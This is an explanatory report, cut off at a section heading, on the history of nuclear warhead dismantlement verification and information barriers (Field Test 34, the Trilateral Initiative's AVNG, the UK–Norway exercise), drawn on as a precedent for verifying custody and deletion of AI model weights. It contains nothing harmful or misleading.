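# Nuclear warhead dismantlement verification and information barriers as a precedent for verifying custody and deletion of model weights

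## What problem do warhead inspectors and weight inspectors share?

Warhead dismantlement verification means checking that a state has taken apart the nuclear weapons it promised to. Secrecy makes this hard, because no state wants a foreign inspector to examine a weapon closely enough to be sure that it is one. From the 1990s, weapons laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material worldwide, tried to solve this problem with information barriers, which are equipment and procedures that take in secret measurement data and release only an agreed, non-secret answer, usually yes or no. The Trilateral Initiative of the United States, Russia and the IAEA (1996–2002) worked on such checks for plutonium taken from weapons. The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, rehearsed inspections on mock warheads. No treaty has used the results of either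 initiative.

Model weights raise a similar problem. They are the numbers, stored as files, that training produces and that a computer needs to run an AI model. If governments or companies agree on who may hold a powerful model, someone will have to check that its weights are where the owner says they are, or that the owner has deleted them, even though the owner will not hand over the files.

In both warhead and weight inspections, a host has to prove a fact about an object whose details it may not reveal, to an inspector who assumes that the host may cheat. (Computing papers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.) *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) describes what each side fears in the warhead case. The host worries that a rival will use leaked design details to tune its countermeasures, and the inspector worries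 that the host will dismantle "hoax objects" and keep the real warheads in a secret reserve. A good procedure therefore has to accept genuine warheads, reject hoaxes and reveal no secrets. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet together. For example, an inspector who approves everything never rejects a genuine warhead and learns no secrets, and an inspector who may open the weapon can tell real from fake.

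### What radiation gives away

In most modern warheads, a shell of high explosive crushes a spherical core of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, known as the pit. The pit then sets off fusion fuel in a second stage beside it. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo explain in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the US Department of Energy counts a warhead as dismantled once workers have separated the explosive from the nuclear material, which leaves the pit intact. At Pantex, the main American dismantlement plant, workers seal the pit in a steel container and store it, so an inspector who arrives afterwards sees only the container.

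Radiation comes out of the can all the same. Gamma rays leave a nucleus at energies characteristic of that nucleus: plutonium-239 has a strong line at 414 kiloelectronvolts (keV), uranium-235 one at 186. A good detector can nearly always identify the isotope from these lines, and their strength carries further information. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, treat the strength of one line as a product:

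C = S × M × G × F × ε × Ω

C is the rate at which the detector counts rays of that energy. S is the number of such rays that one gram of the isotope emits each second, and M is the isotope's mass. G is the fraction of rays that escape from the material itself, F the fraction that get through everything around it, ε the detector's efficiency, and Ω the share of all directions that the detector covers. An inspector can look up S in physics tables, measure ε and estimate Ω. The remaining unknowns, M, G and F, depend on the design, meaning how much material there is, how thick it is and what surrounds it. Matter stops low-energy rays more readily than high-energy ones, so an inspector who compares count rates at several energies can begin to estimate M, G and F separately.

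Inspectors can also count neutrons. Plutonium-240, which makes up about 6 per cent of typical American weapons-grade plutonium, splits spontaneously and emits neutrons, so a neutron count combined with the isotopic make-up indicates the mass. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, survey both kinds of measurement and ask how well they characterise an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know. Persbo and Bjørningstad, in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, list mass, configuration and isotopic make-up as sensitive, so the host wants to withhold the same readings that would convince an inspector.

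A host may also have no legal right to share warhead design information. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges nuclear-weapon states "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. This wording does not mention inspections. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reports that many read it as a ban on passing on design information gained during verification, and that some states, including the United Kingdom, go further and hold that the inspector must not learn any. Cliff and colleagues extend the duty to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Persbo and Bjørningstad think the law is less settled, and question whether an accidental leak counts as assistance and whether facts about non-nuclear parts count at all. The treaty restricts sharing less between two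 nuclear-weapon states, where national security becomes the main obstacle.

### What a weight file is

A stored model is one or more files of numbers called parameters. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes if each is stored in two. Either version fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

Owners keep model weights secret because anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without paying for the training, and can train it further to remove its refusals. A state may also want to keep the capability from a rival. Someone who reads out all the weights has the model, whereas someone who learns a warhead's design still has to obtain plutonium and build the warhead. This difference matters for everything an inspector might do.

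A file doesn't emit gamma lines as a warhead does, but its owner can compute a hash from it, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a one-page letter or a terabyte of weights. A host could give an inspector those 32 bytes, and the inspector could later check that the file still produces them, without seeing any of the weights. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not what the file does, and a host can hash a terabyte of random numbers as easily as a model.

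### Four claims

"The host has complied" bundles together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to keep four of them apart.

| Claim | How a host could cheat with a warhead | How a host could cheat with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the item is what the host says it is | Present a dummy | Present a weaker model, or random numbers |
| Custody: the item has stayed where it was | Swap it between two visits | Move the drive, or read the file out, between two visits |
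| Elimination: the item no longer exists in usable form | Show parts from a spare stock and keep the weapon whole | Remove the file's name and leave the data on the drive |
| Full declaration: the host has left nothing out | Keep warheads in a secret reserve | Keep a copy on a machine that the inspector has never heard of |

The claims depend on one another. Proof that a host destroyed an object means little if the object was a dummy, and an identity check made in March means little in June unless custody was maintained in between. The claim that the host has declared everything is somewhat separate, because even perfect evidence about every declared item can't establish it. It is also far harder to establish for files than for warheads, because anyone with access to a file can copy it.

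Persbo and Bjørningstad have a warhead inspector ask much the same questions, and they doubt that inspection can ever fully answer them. They argue that nobody can prove a weapon is genuine without opening it and checking it against a clear guide, so a verification scheme has to accept some uncertainty. American officials had been trying since the 1960s to measure how much uncertainty would remain and how much secret information inspections would reveal.

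### Confidence against secrecy, 1967–1997

In 1967 the United States was offering to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. Soviet inspectors might then have to watch American weapons being destroyed. Field Test 34 was a rehearsal with American military officers in the inspectors' role. Over four months, at four nuclear plants, they examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, under four levels of access. At each level they had to call every weapon real or fake, while classification specialists counted the secrets on view. Cliff and colleagues reproduce the results:

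| Access to the weapons | Correct calls | Classified items exposed at the weapon inspection | Classified items exposed in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, weight, dimensions | 48% | 2 | 34 |
| Plus a look through open access doors, and Geiger counters | 68% | 4 | 41 |
| Plus cameras, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 75% | 6 | 60 |
| Plus X-ray plates | 80% | 58 | 112 |

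The original report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), gives 49 and 81 per cent correct for the lowest and highest levels of access. Either way, inspectors with the least access were guessing. Since 40 of the 72 weapons were real, an inspector who called every weapon real would have got 56 per cent right.

At the weapon inspection itself, two more exposed secrets came with a gain of 20 percentage points, while the X-ray plates exposed 52 more and came with a gain of only five. Even the five-point gain is doubtful, because the four-man teams did worse with the plates (78 per cent) than without them (89). The number of secrets is a crude measure, since it counts a trivial detail the same as a vital one. The organisers also made no attempt to hide anything, and a specially prepared plant would have exposed fewer secrets. But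 the agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

The test also showed that a host who controls the instruments can usually cheat undetected. Inspectors checked the purity and isotopic content of the recovered plutonium and uranium in the plants' own laboratories, where staff secretly swapped material or altered the equipment, in some cases adjusting a mass spectrometer by remote control so that it overstated the uranium-235. The staff cheated on 187 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven. The agency called this four per cent detection rate "a substantial risk for the evader", but that seems to overstate the risk, because most of the seven came to light through broken equipment or staff mistakes. A team of three professional laboratory scientists caught none. The inspections also put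 the host's secrets at risk. One team picked up a minute radioactive sample in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information.

The Soviet Union wanted limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea, but the United States argued that nobody could verify them. To show that verification was possible, the Soviet side let a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, take readings from a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea, on 5 July 1989. The team placed a first-rate germanium gamma-ray detector on the launch tube, with nothing to filter what they saw. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), neither government had knowingly allowed outsiders to take such measurements before. Soviet scientists also flew a neutron detector past in a helicopter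 and detected the warhead's plutonium-240 from as far as 76 metres away.

The American detector recorded for about 24 minutes above the warhead and found clear lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter and colleagues tried to infer the warhead's design from the data but could not, because a change in one dimension or mass could offset a change in another. The data fitted a plutonium mass anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms, a plutonium radius from 5.4 to 8 centimetres, and an explosive layer from 3 to 10 centimetres thick. The team concluded that such readings reveal no sensitive design information if the inspector measures from only a few positions and for less than an hour.

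Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, has suggested that a series of readings at different distances might have revealed the spacing between the warhead's two stages, as Cliff and colleagues report. The data the team did collect put the plutonium-240 share at about 4 per cent, and traces of uranium-232 showed that the Soviets had recycled reactor uranium into weapons. Whether this information is "sensitive" depends on who sets the definition. The readings also did not fully establish that the object was a warhead. They showed that the tube held weapon materials, but the hosts had told the visitors which tube held a warhead, and Anderson and colleagues mention suggestions that the object was not a warhead at all.

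Macdonald and Kemp later worked out how a host could reckon the leak. If Θ stands for the warhead's secret properties and X for the readings, then the inspector's average gain in knowledge, in bits, is

I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p_0(X))

The term on the left, the mutual information, measures how closely the readings depend on the secret. The host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector's expertise. The term on the right measures how far the inspector's expectations about the readings, p_0, were from the truth, and the host can only guess at it. Neither term can be negative, so on average the inspector learns something from any reading that depends on the secret, and the host can compute a minimum for the leak but no general maximum. A single yes-or-no answer limits the left-hand term to one bit, while a full gamma spectrum can carry many. Fetter and colleagues had already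 suggested in 1990 limiting detectors to a few narrow energy bands around the lines that matter.

The third early attempt was a desk study. In autumn 1996 the US Department of Energy, expecting a further arms treaty with Russia, asked its experts how inspectors might monitor dismantlement at its plants. The experts compared four options, from watching only storage areas and the route to the plant door up to observing the disassembly itself. They rated their confidence in each option with and without inspectors having access to restricted weapon data, relying on judgement rather than test results. Without the data, they rated the lightest option low and the other three moderate. Direct observation with the classified details masked rated no better than controlling everything that entered and left a closed-off area. Ratings reached high only when inspectors had the data, and sharing it would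 have required a formal agreement between the two governments. Anderson and colleagues summarise the finding more severely, saying that even a "reasonable" level of confidence would probably need such an agreement.

All these ratings were based on the assumption that the item arriving at the plant was a warhead, which the experts found very difficult to check. Inspectors might have to establish a chain of custody from the military base where the weapon was deployed or stored, using seals, cameras, tags and records to show that nobody had swapped it. They might also have to match the warhead's radiation signature, which was itself secret, to those of the parts removed from it. The Trilateral Initiative, launched in September of the same year, was meant to find a way to measure such an item without showing the inspector the measurement.

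## How did the Trilateral Initiative check secret plutonium with yes-or-no answers?

In 1993, the United States placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection, but it could take the material back at will (Shea, *The Trilateral Initiative*). The agency also had no way to inspect plutonium weapon parts, because its usual instruments would have revealed secrets. The Russian atomic energy minister, the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in Vienna on 17 September 1996 to deal with both problems. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023) traces the initiative to commitments by Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin about letting the IAEA verify material from weapons.

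Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative throughout its six years, lists four levels of verification that the parties considered. At Level 1, the IAEA would accept only unclassified material, which needed no new system. At Level 2, it would accept classified items but would not try to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. At Level 3, it would confirm that an item was a warhead or a specified component, down to the model. At Level 4, it would start earlier, when the warheads came off their missiles. The parties chose Level 2. Level 3 would have put far more secrets at risk and required the IAEA to have templates of genuine warheads to compare items against.

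The choice of Level 2 meant that inspection would begin after dismantlement, when the plutonium was already in a sealed container. The Initiative did not check whether a warhead had been taken apart or whether the plutonium had ever been in one. The host would no longer be claiming that the item was a warhead, only that it was a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium that would stay out of weapons.

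A Joint Working Group of American, Russian and IAEA experts first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it was physically unable to pick up secrets. They found none. They turned instead to sensitive instruments behind an information barrier, and by 2002 they had worked out the method only for plutonium, as Mayhew notes in *Verification Is Possible*. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, give the three attributes that the experts agreed to test:

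- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, which could differ from one site to another.

Secrecy also complicated calibration. Inspectors normally check an instrument on samples from the stock they are about to inspect, after measuring those samples independently. Here, an independent measurement would have revealed the secrets, so the experts needed methods they could calibrate on unclassified plutonium, even if it was quite unlike the real items.

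### From radiation to three lights

The Trilateral Initiative specified a measuring system called Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays (AVNG). It combined two kinds of instrument that the IAEA already used in civil plants.

One was a germanium gamma-ray detector. Plutonium's characteristic gamma lines settle the first attribute. For the ratio, the system compared lines of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 in a narrow band near 640 keV. The formula in the previous section shows why a narrow band helps. At almost equal energies, the container and the plutonium itself absorb almost equal shares of both kinds of ray, and the detector is almost equally sensitive to both. The unknown factors G and F therefore nearly cancel, along with ε and Ω, which leaves

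M₂₄₀ / M₂₃₉ ≈ (C₂₄₀ / C₂₃₉) × (S₂₃₉ / S₂₄₀)

With only count rates (C) and emission rates (S) left, nobody has to know how thick the item is or what surrounds it.

The other instrument was a neutron multiplicity counter, a hollow cylinder that held the whole container. In the version that Russia later built, the walls held 164 tubes of helium-3 gas set in polyethylene. The plastic slows neutrons down, and the gas captures them and produces an electrical pulse. A splitting nucleus usually releases several neutrons at once, while alpha particles hitting light elements such as oxygen release them one at a time. The electronics therefore record how often neutrons arrive in total, in near-simultaneous pairs, and in triplets. From these three rates the software can solve for three unknowns: the rate of spontaneous fission, the number of neutrons that come from alpha particles, and the number of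 further fissions that neutrons cause inside the plutonium. The rate of spontaneous fission gives the mass of plutonium-240, and combining this with the gamma-ray ratio gives the total plutonium mass.

Suppose a host presents an imaginary container, and the mass threshold is 2 kilograms.

1. The gamma detector finds plutonium lines well above the background. The first light turns green.
2. The lines near 640 keV give a ratio of 0.0625, or one gram of plutonium-240 for every 16 grams of plutonium-239. This is below 0.1, so the second light turns green.
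3. The neutron counter finds 150 grams of plutonium-240. Ignoring the rarer isotopes, each gram of it belongs to 17 grams of plutonium, so the container holds about 2,550 grams. The third light turns green.

The neutron reading alone would not have been enough. In spent reactor fuel the ratio might be 0.25, so the same 150 grams of plutonium-240 would be part of only 750 grams of plutonium, and the second and third lights would both turn red.

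The inspector sees only yes-or-no lights, not these numbers. In the design that Langner and colleagues describe, each instrument feeds an analyser, a simple computer that calculates the ratio or the mass. A separate unit compares the results with the thresholds and sends a yes or no to the lights through a data barrier, which lets only the agreed signal through, in one direction. Shielded cabinets stop electromagnetic signals from getting in or out. The operator has switches to select one of four measurements, but no keyboard. The system must complete a fixed start-up sequence of calibration and background checks before it will measure an item.

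The designers also wanted secret data to exist as briefly as possible. The computers have no hard drives and run from chips that nobody can rewrite. They hold measurements only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Both instruments should preferably collect data at the same time, because otherwise the first set of secret readings would have to stay in memory until the second was collected.

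The system has two modes. In open mode, which is for unclassified test items, inspectors can attach a monitor or printer and see the raw data. In secure mode, the default, they see only the lights. A device called the security watchdog controls the power and cuts it if anyone opens a cabinet in secure mode. The memory then empties, and the system can't restart until someone takes it out of the secure state. The watchdog is connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment receives no signal about which mode it is in. This protects the inspector, because a machine that could detect secure mode could measure the test items correctly and show a green light for everything else.

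### What three green lights are worth

A pass shows that the container holds plutonium of roughly the right kind and more than the threshold amount. It doesn't reveal the actual mass or ratio, and the AVNG doesn't report the item's shape or what else is in the container. Three lights can form eight patterns, so by Macdonald and Kemp's measure the readings can carry at most three bits about the secret properties, and much less if everyone expects a pass.

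This limit depends on the thresholds staying fixed. If inspectors could change the mass threshold between measurements, each answer could halve the range of possible masses. Ten answers would narrow a range of 4 kilograms to about 4 grams, if the instrument were that precise. The thresholds themselves must also not be secret. The ratio of 0.1 was safe because, as Shea notes, both countries' weapons plutonium is known to contain at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

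The ratio test is also fairly loose. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), defines weapons-grade plutonium as at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, but a mixture of the two isotopes passes the test above about 91 per cent. This makes little practical difference to a state trying to cheat, since plutonium just below the definition is still hard to obtain and still dangerous.

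The larger weakness is that any suitable plutonium will pass, whatever its history. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Bulatov and colleagues, 2010) describes test items that Russia later made for the AVNG. They were cans of plutonium dioxide powder, and the plutonium came from power-reactor fuel reprocessed at a Russian plant. One can held about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, just under 91 per cent of it plutonium-239. It turned all three lights green, although the plutonium had never been part of a weapon.

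How much substitution matters depends on the claim being verified. If the aim is to take weapons-usable plutonium out of circulation, a host who substitutes one lump for another has still given up several kilograms of it. But if the aim is to confirm that a warhead is gone, three green lights are almost no evidence, because the host could hand over plutonium from a stockpile and keep the warhead. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) calls the attribute approach "relatively adequate" for an arrangement meant to build confidence. That seems fair for the purpose the parties chose, but it would be too generous for Level 3. Testing only the general properties of model weights would leave the same gap.

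### Two American prototypes

American experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in June 1999. They mixed technical solutions to provoke discussion, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom-built microcomputer running as little software as possible. The three parties then wrote general requirements for the AVNG.

A second prototype followed in the summer of 2000, at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. This was an American event for a Russian delegation, outside the Initiative, though many of the same experts took part. The system tested six attributes rather than three:

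| Attribute | How the system decided |
|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma lines stand out from the background at the five-sigma level |
| Weapons-grade ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | A threshold date of 1 January 1997 separates "old" plutonium from "new" |
| No oxide | Oxide counts as present only if both the neutron data and a gamma line at 871 keV indicate it |
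| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors, out of eight around the item, differs from the average by more than 15 per cent |

The mass threshold shows how designers can base a test on a public fact. The United States had declassified the statement that every plutonium pit in its weapons contains at least 500 grams, so a green light at 500 grams revealed nothing new about an American pit.

Checking additional attributes makes a hoax harder. A can of oxide powder should fail the oxide test, and an irregular pile of plutonium plates may fail the symmetry test. But a symmetrical lump of old plutonium metal would still pass, and each added yes-or-no light reveals a little more about the item being inspected.

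The hosts also measured a real nuclear weapon component, which the AVNG's later demonstration did not include. They began in open mode with two unclassified plutonium samples, so that the Russians could compare the lights with the data. They then switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component. Still in secure mode, they remeasured whichever of the two samples the Russians chose, to show that the lights were consistent. Finally, they set off the watchdog to show that it shut the system down.

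Both prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, according to Langner and colleagues. The designers had not fully provided for this problem. The machines gave no diagnostic information in secure mode, so engineers spent a long time looking for causes they could not observe. The information barrier has to block error messages because they describe what is happening inside the machine, which is also what makes them useful to engineers.

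Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes on a private display that only the host could see. The codes could not leak secrets to the host, which already knows them. To assure the inspector that the host could not use the connection to interfere, the proposal put a one-way data barrier on that line too. The team also had too few kinds of reference plutonium to learn how the system behaved across the range of items it might measure, and regretted not using computer simulations more.

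### The Russian machine

The version closest to the agreed design came after the Initiative had ended. On 30 November 2001, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov signed an American-funded contract to develop, test and demonstrate an AVNG. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues report in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* that making certified plutonium samples was among the hardest parts of the job. The laboratory demonstrated the system to an American delegation in June 2009, more than seven years after signing. Luke attributes some of the delay to staff turnover and some to budgets and policymakers.

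The Russian engineers housed the system in a shielded room instead of the shielded cabinets the Americans had used, and relied more on software to control access to information. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* that the unclassified samples sat in standard AT-400R storage containers with two grooves cut around the outside. The machine would enter open mode only if optical sensors detected the grooves, so an operator could not expose a secret item by pressing the wrong button.

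Only the control computer received the signal from these sensors. A separate measurement computer processed the radiation data and could send information to the control computer but not receive any from it, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe in *AVNG Authentication Features*. This design applied the earlier idea of hiding the mode from the measuring equipment.

The Americans followed the demonstration from a conference room because the AVNG stood in a secure area. They could phone the operators in the mornings and watched the video in the afternoons. To check that the video was genuine and recent, they handed over objects the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also asked the operators by phone to smile and wave. These measures at least tied the recording to a particular day, but how far they can make a rival's equipment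 trustworthy is a wider question of authentication.

Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe the three days of measurements in *AVNG System Demonstration*. The table lists the measurements alongside the certified properties of the four plutonium samples. The mass threshold was 2 kilograms.

| Certified ratio | Certified plutonium mass | Correct lights (presence, ratio, mass) | Runs at the demonstration |
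|---|---|---|---|
| 0.072 | 994 g | Green, green, red | Two in open mode |
| 0.072 | 3,477 g | Green, green, green | One in open mode |
| 0.254 | 999 g | Green, red, red | Two in open mode, one in secure mode |
| 0.107 | 2,006 g | Green, red, green | None listed |

The operators also measured an "imitator" that contained no plutonium but gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. The correct lights came on for every measurement. The system shut down properly when the operators opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the mains. At the Americans' request, they tried to calibrate it with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

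These good results come from easy cases. Every sample the operators ran was well clear of both thresholds. The runs don't include the sample that would have tested the machine's precision, which had a ratio just above 0.1 and cleared the mass threshold by only 6 grams. *Testing the AVNG*, a paper from the same project, reports that the laboratory had tested the thresholds beforehand. The single secure-mode run used ordinary reactor plutonium, in a container whose groove the operators had filled in to make it pass for a classified one. None of the runs measured a weapon component. Mayhew points out that the IAEA, the intended inspector, would still have had to authenticate the machine for itself.

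### Keeping the plutonium out of weapons

The AVNG was meant only as the entry check. After a container passed, inspectors would seal it and monitor it in storage until the host was ready to convert the plutonium into a form with no secret properties. In the plan that Shea describes, IAEA inspectors would normally stay outside the conversion plant and check everything that crossed its perimeter, using the attribute test on containers going in and ordinary IAEA measurements on the material coming out. Once a year they would enter under managed access, with limits on what they could see, to check that no warhead parts were piling up inside and nobody had made a hidden opening.

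Measuring every container repeatedly would have been slow, so the group relied on samples. It sized them on the assumption that the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change, a working rule that was never formally adopted. Suppose that a store holds 1,000 containers and the host has emptied ten of them. An inspector who picks n containers at random misses all ten with a probability of about (1 − n/1,000)¹⁰. To keep this below 5 per cent, the inspector has to measure about 260 containers. This workload explains why Langner and colleagues were interested in quicker, cruder instruments for screening, and in simple radiation probes that could show that a container had not left its place in the store.

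The initiative's legal framework was a Model Verification Agreement, a draft that each state could use as the basis for its own agreement with the IAEA. Mayhew says the main difference from existing voluntary arrangements was that a state could not withdraw plutonium after submitting it. The plutonium would stay under monitoring indefinitely, though a state could export it if the importing state kept it under IAEA safeguards (the agency's checks against military use), or could move it to another IAEA verification arrangement. The parties also discussed letting a state swap it for an equal amount of material with equivalent isotopic content that was not already under inspection. Monitoring could end altogether only when the material had been used up, or had been diluted or otherwise made "practically irrecoverable".

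Without this rule, the measurements would have had little value for disarmament. A state could have shown the IAEA genuine weapons plutonium, received credit for disarming, and rebuilt its warheads from the same plutonium a few years later.

According to Shea, by November 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on the draft and had more or less settled how inspections would start at storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors. In 2002 the parties declared the study a success and closed it, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, which neither did.

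The working group's final report found "no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from undertaking a verification mission". That is hard to reconcile with the unresolved problem of finding equipment that all three parties could trust. If the IAEA supplied the instruments, the Americans or Russians would examine them by undisclosed methods, and might reject them without giving a reason or even returning them. If the instruments passed, the IAEA would have to make sure that nobody had altered them. The group agreed that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but it never completed that process, and Shea himself listed authentication among the unresolved issues at the 2014 seminar.

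Nobody had settled who would pay, either. In 1999 the IAEA's director general set out five options, which ranged from relying on voluntary contributions to using the agency's regular budget. The parties never agreed on an official cost figure. Mayhew cites an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of maintaining a nuclear arsenal.

In parallel talks on disposing of surplus plutonium, the United States and Russia debated whether mixing it with highly radioactive waste and sealing the mixture in glass would be irreversible. Russian experts objected that a state could too easily undo this. The Americans answered that the radiation would be a sufficient deterrent, especially since the United States had other plutonium in storage that it could use without any chemical separation. That is a sensible argument about why a state wouldn't bother to recover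 the plutonium, but the Russians were asking whether it could. The argument also makes the disposal look irreversible only because the state has kept plenty of plutonium elsewhere.

Mayhew thinks more time would probably have resolved all three issues. That is plausible for equipment and money, but the evidence on irreversibility suggests otherwise. The plutonium disposal talks went on for years after the Initiative closed, and the two sides still had not agreed on what "practically irrecoverable" meant when Russia suspended its participation in 2016.

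## What did the UK and Norway learn from rehearsing a dismantlement?

Most members of the NPT have no nuclear weapons, but no such state was a party to the Trilateral Initiative. In 2005 the United Kingdom offered to work on verification with any interested non-nuclear-weapon state. Norway accepted, and the UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper the two countries wrote for an NPT conference, describes it as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate in this field.

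Norway helped design both the inspection and the measuring equipment, so the British experts could not use their knowledge of real warheads, even to choose a setting on a machine. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a follow-up paper by the two governments, says that nobody discussed or used, even tacitly, information that could help someone build a weapon.

The planners therefore invented a scenario in which Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, had ten "Odin" gravity bombs left and invited Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons, to verify that it was dismantling one of them. Hoibraten (2011), a Norwegian participant, explains that the partners considered verifying one warhead out of many the "easiest" task. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, stood in for the bomb's plutonium pit. The planners also swapped the two countries' roles, so Norway played the host and British experts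 played the inspectors.

This protected British secrets but made the exercise less realistic. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation VERTIC independently observed the first exercises, point out that the Norwegians could not know which details a weapons laboratory would most want to hide. They used their own judgement about what to protect.

### Following the bomb through the plant

In December 2008, the inspectors toured the mock plant, set up at a real Norwegian nuclear site, and negotiated the terms of managed access, meaning what they could see, carry and do there. They asked to measure the bomb outside its container, which would have shown that the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the box. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

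Both teams left believing they had settled most issues, but many details were still open. The planners filled the gaps with invented meeting minutes, which many of the British players never read.

The monitoring visit followed in June 2009 and lasted several days. The inspectors tracked the item like this:

1. They swept the empty dismantlement area with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors, then put seals on the inside of it. Using both kinds of detector made it harder for the host to shield a hidden source.
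2. The bomb arrived in a closed container. An information barrier checked it for cobalt-60 and showed a green light.
3. Host staff took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors checked all people, equipment and containers going in or out, except for the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
4. After each stage of dismantlement, the pit came out in a different container. The barrier had to show green again before the inspectors sealed it. They measured all the other containers with ordinary detectors to confirm that they held nothing radioactive, which needed no barrier because an empty container has no secret readings.
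5. The pit went into a monitored store, and the inspectors swept the dismantlement area once more.

If an item goes into an empty room, one radioactive container comes out, and the room is empty again, then nobody has left the item behind. The information barrier showed green all four times the inspectors used it.

The hosts supplied the seals, so they could have replaced a broken one with a copy. To prevent this, the inspectors added their own glitter, scattered at random in glue. They photographed each pattern and later flicked between the old and new pictures on a screen to look for changes. This worked well, but other parts of the scheme were weaker, as Cliff and colleagues and the two governments report:

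| Measure | What it was for | Weakness in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation sweeps | Finding hidden sources and diverted material | Slow, and tools under covers could have concealed a shielded container |
| Seals | Showing whether anyone had opened a door or container | Some peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal |
| Cameras | Watching ceilings and unused exits while inspectors were away | The teams only pretended to install them |
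| Information barrier | Confirming the declared material | Any suitable cobalt-60 source would have passed |
| Documents with serial numbers and dates | Linking the item to the Odin bombs | The host could have forged them |

During the exercise, an employee who knew nothing about it pulled on a door and disturbed the seals. Cliff and colleagues credit the cameras with clearing this up, but both the cameras and their footage were imaginary. The incident is a good reason to have a second layer of protection, but it provides little evidence of how well real cameras would have worked.

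The hosts had difficulties too. They were supposed to take all the measurements, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them instead. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host staff and could measure containers unsupervised. Other controls were strict. The hosts issued numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards. They banned tissues, even for inspectors with heavy colds, because inspectors could use them to smuggle out tiny samples like the one that revealed classified information in Field Test 34.

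The hosts also worried that harmless facts could become sensitive in combination, so they preferred to agree to requests only "in principle" until they had seen the full list. This is a sensible precaution for any host who answers questions one at a time.

In their final report, the inspectors expressed high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, which is a claim about custody. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged in 2010 that none of the measures could confirm that the object had originally been an Odin bomb. Specialists call the difficulty of showing that the first item is genuine the "initialisation problem". Custody in the exercise began at the door of the dismantlement plant, which several inspectors thought was too late. The American desk study that began in 1996 had raised the same concern.

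The inspectors' confidence is also hard to assess because the hosts, unlike those in Field Test 34, never tried to cheat, so the exercise produced no detection rate. The teams identified several moments when a host could have diverted material, but suggested that a real host might not risk it because these chances were unpredictable and unlikely to recur. That is a fair point about a single visit, but over a long programme a state could study the inspectors' habits and prepare.

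### A host who puts security first

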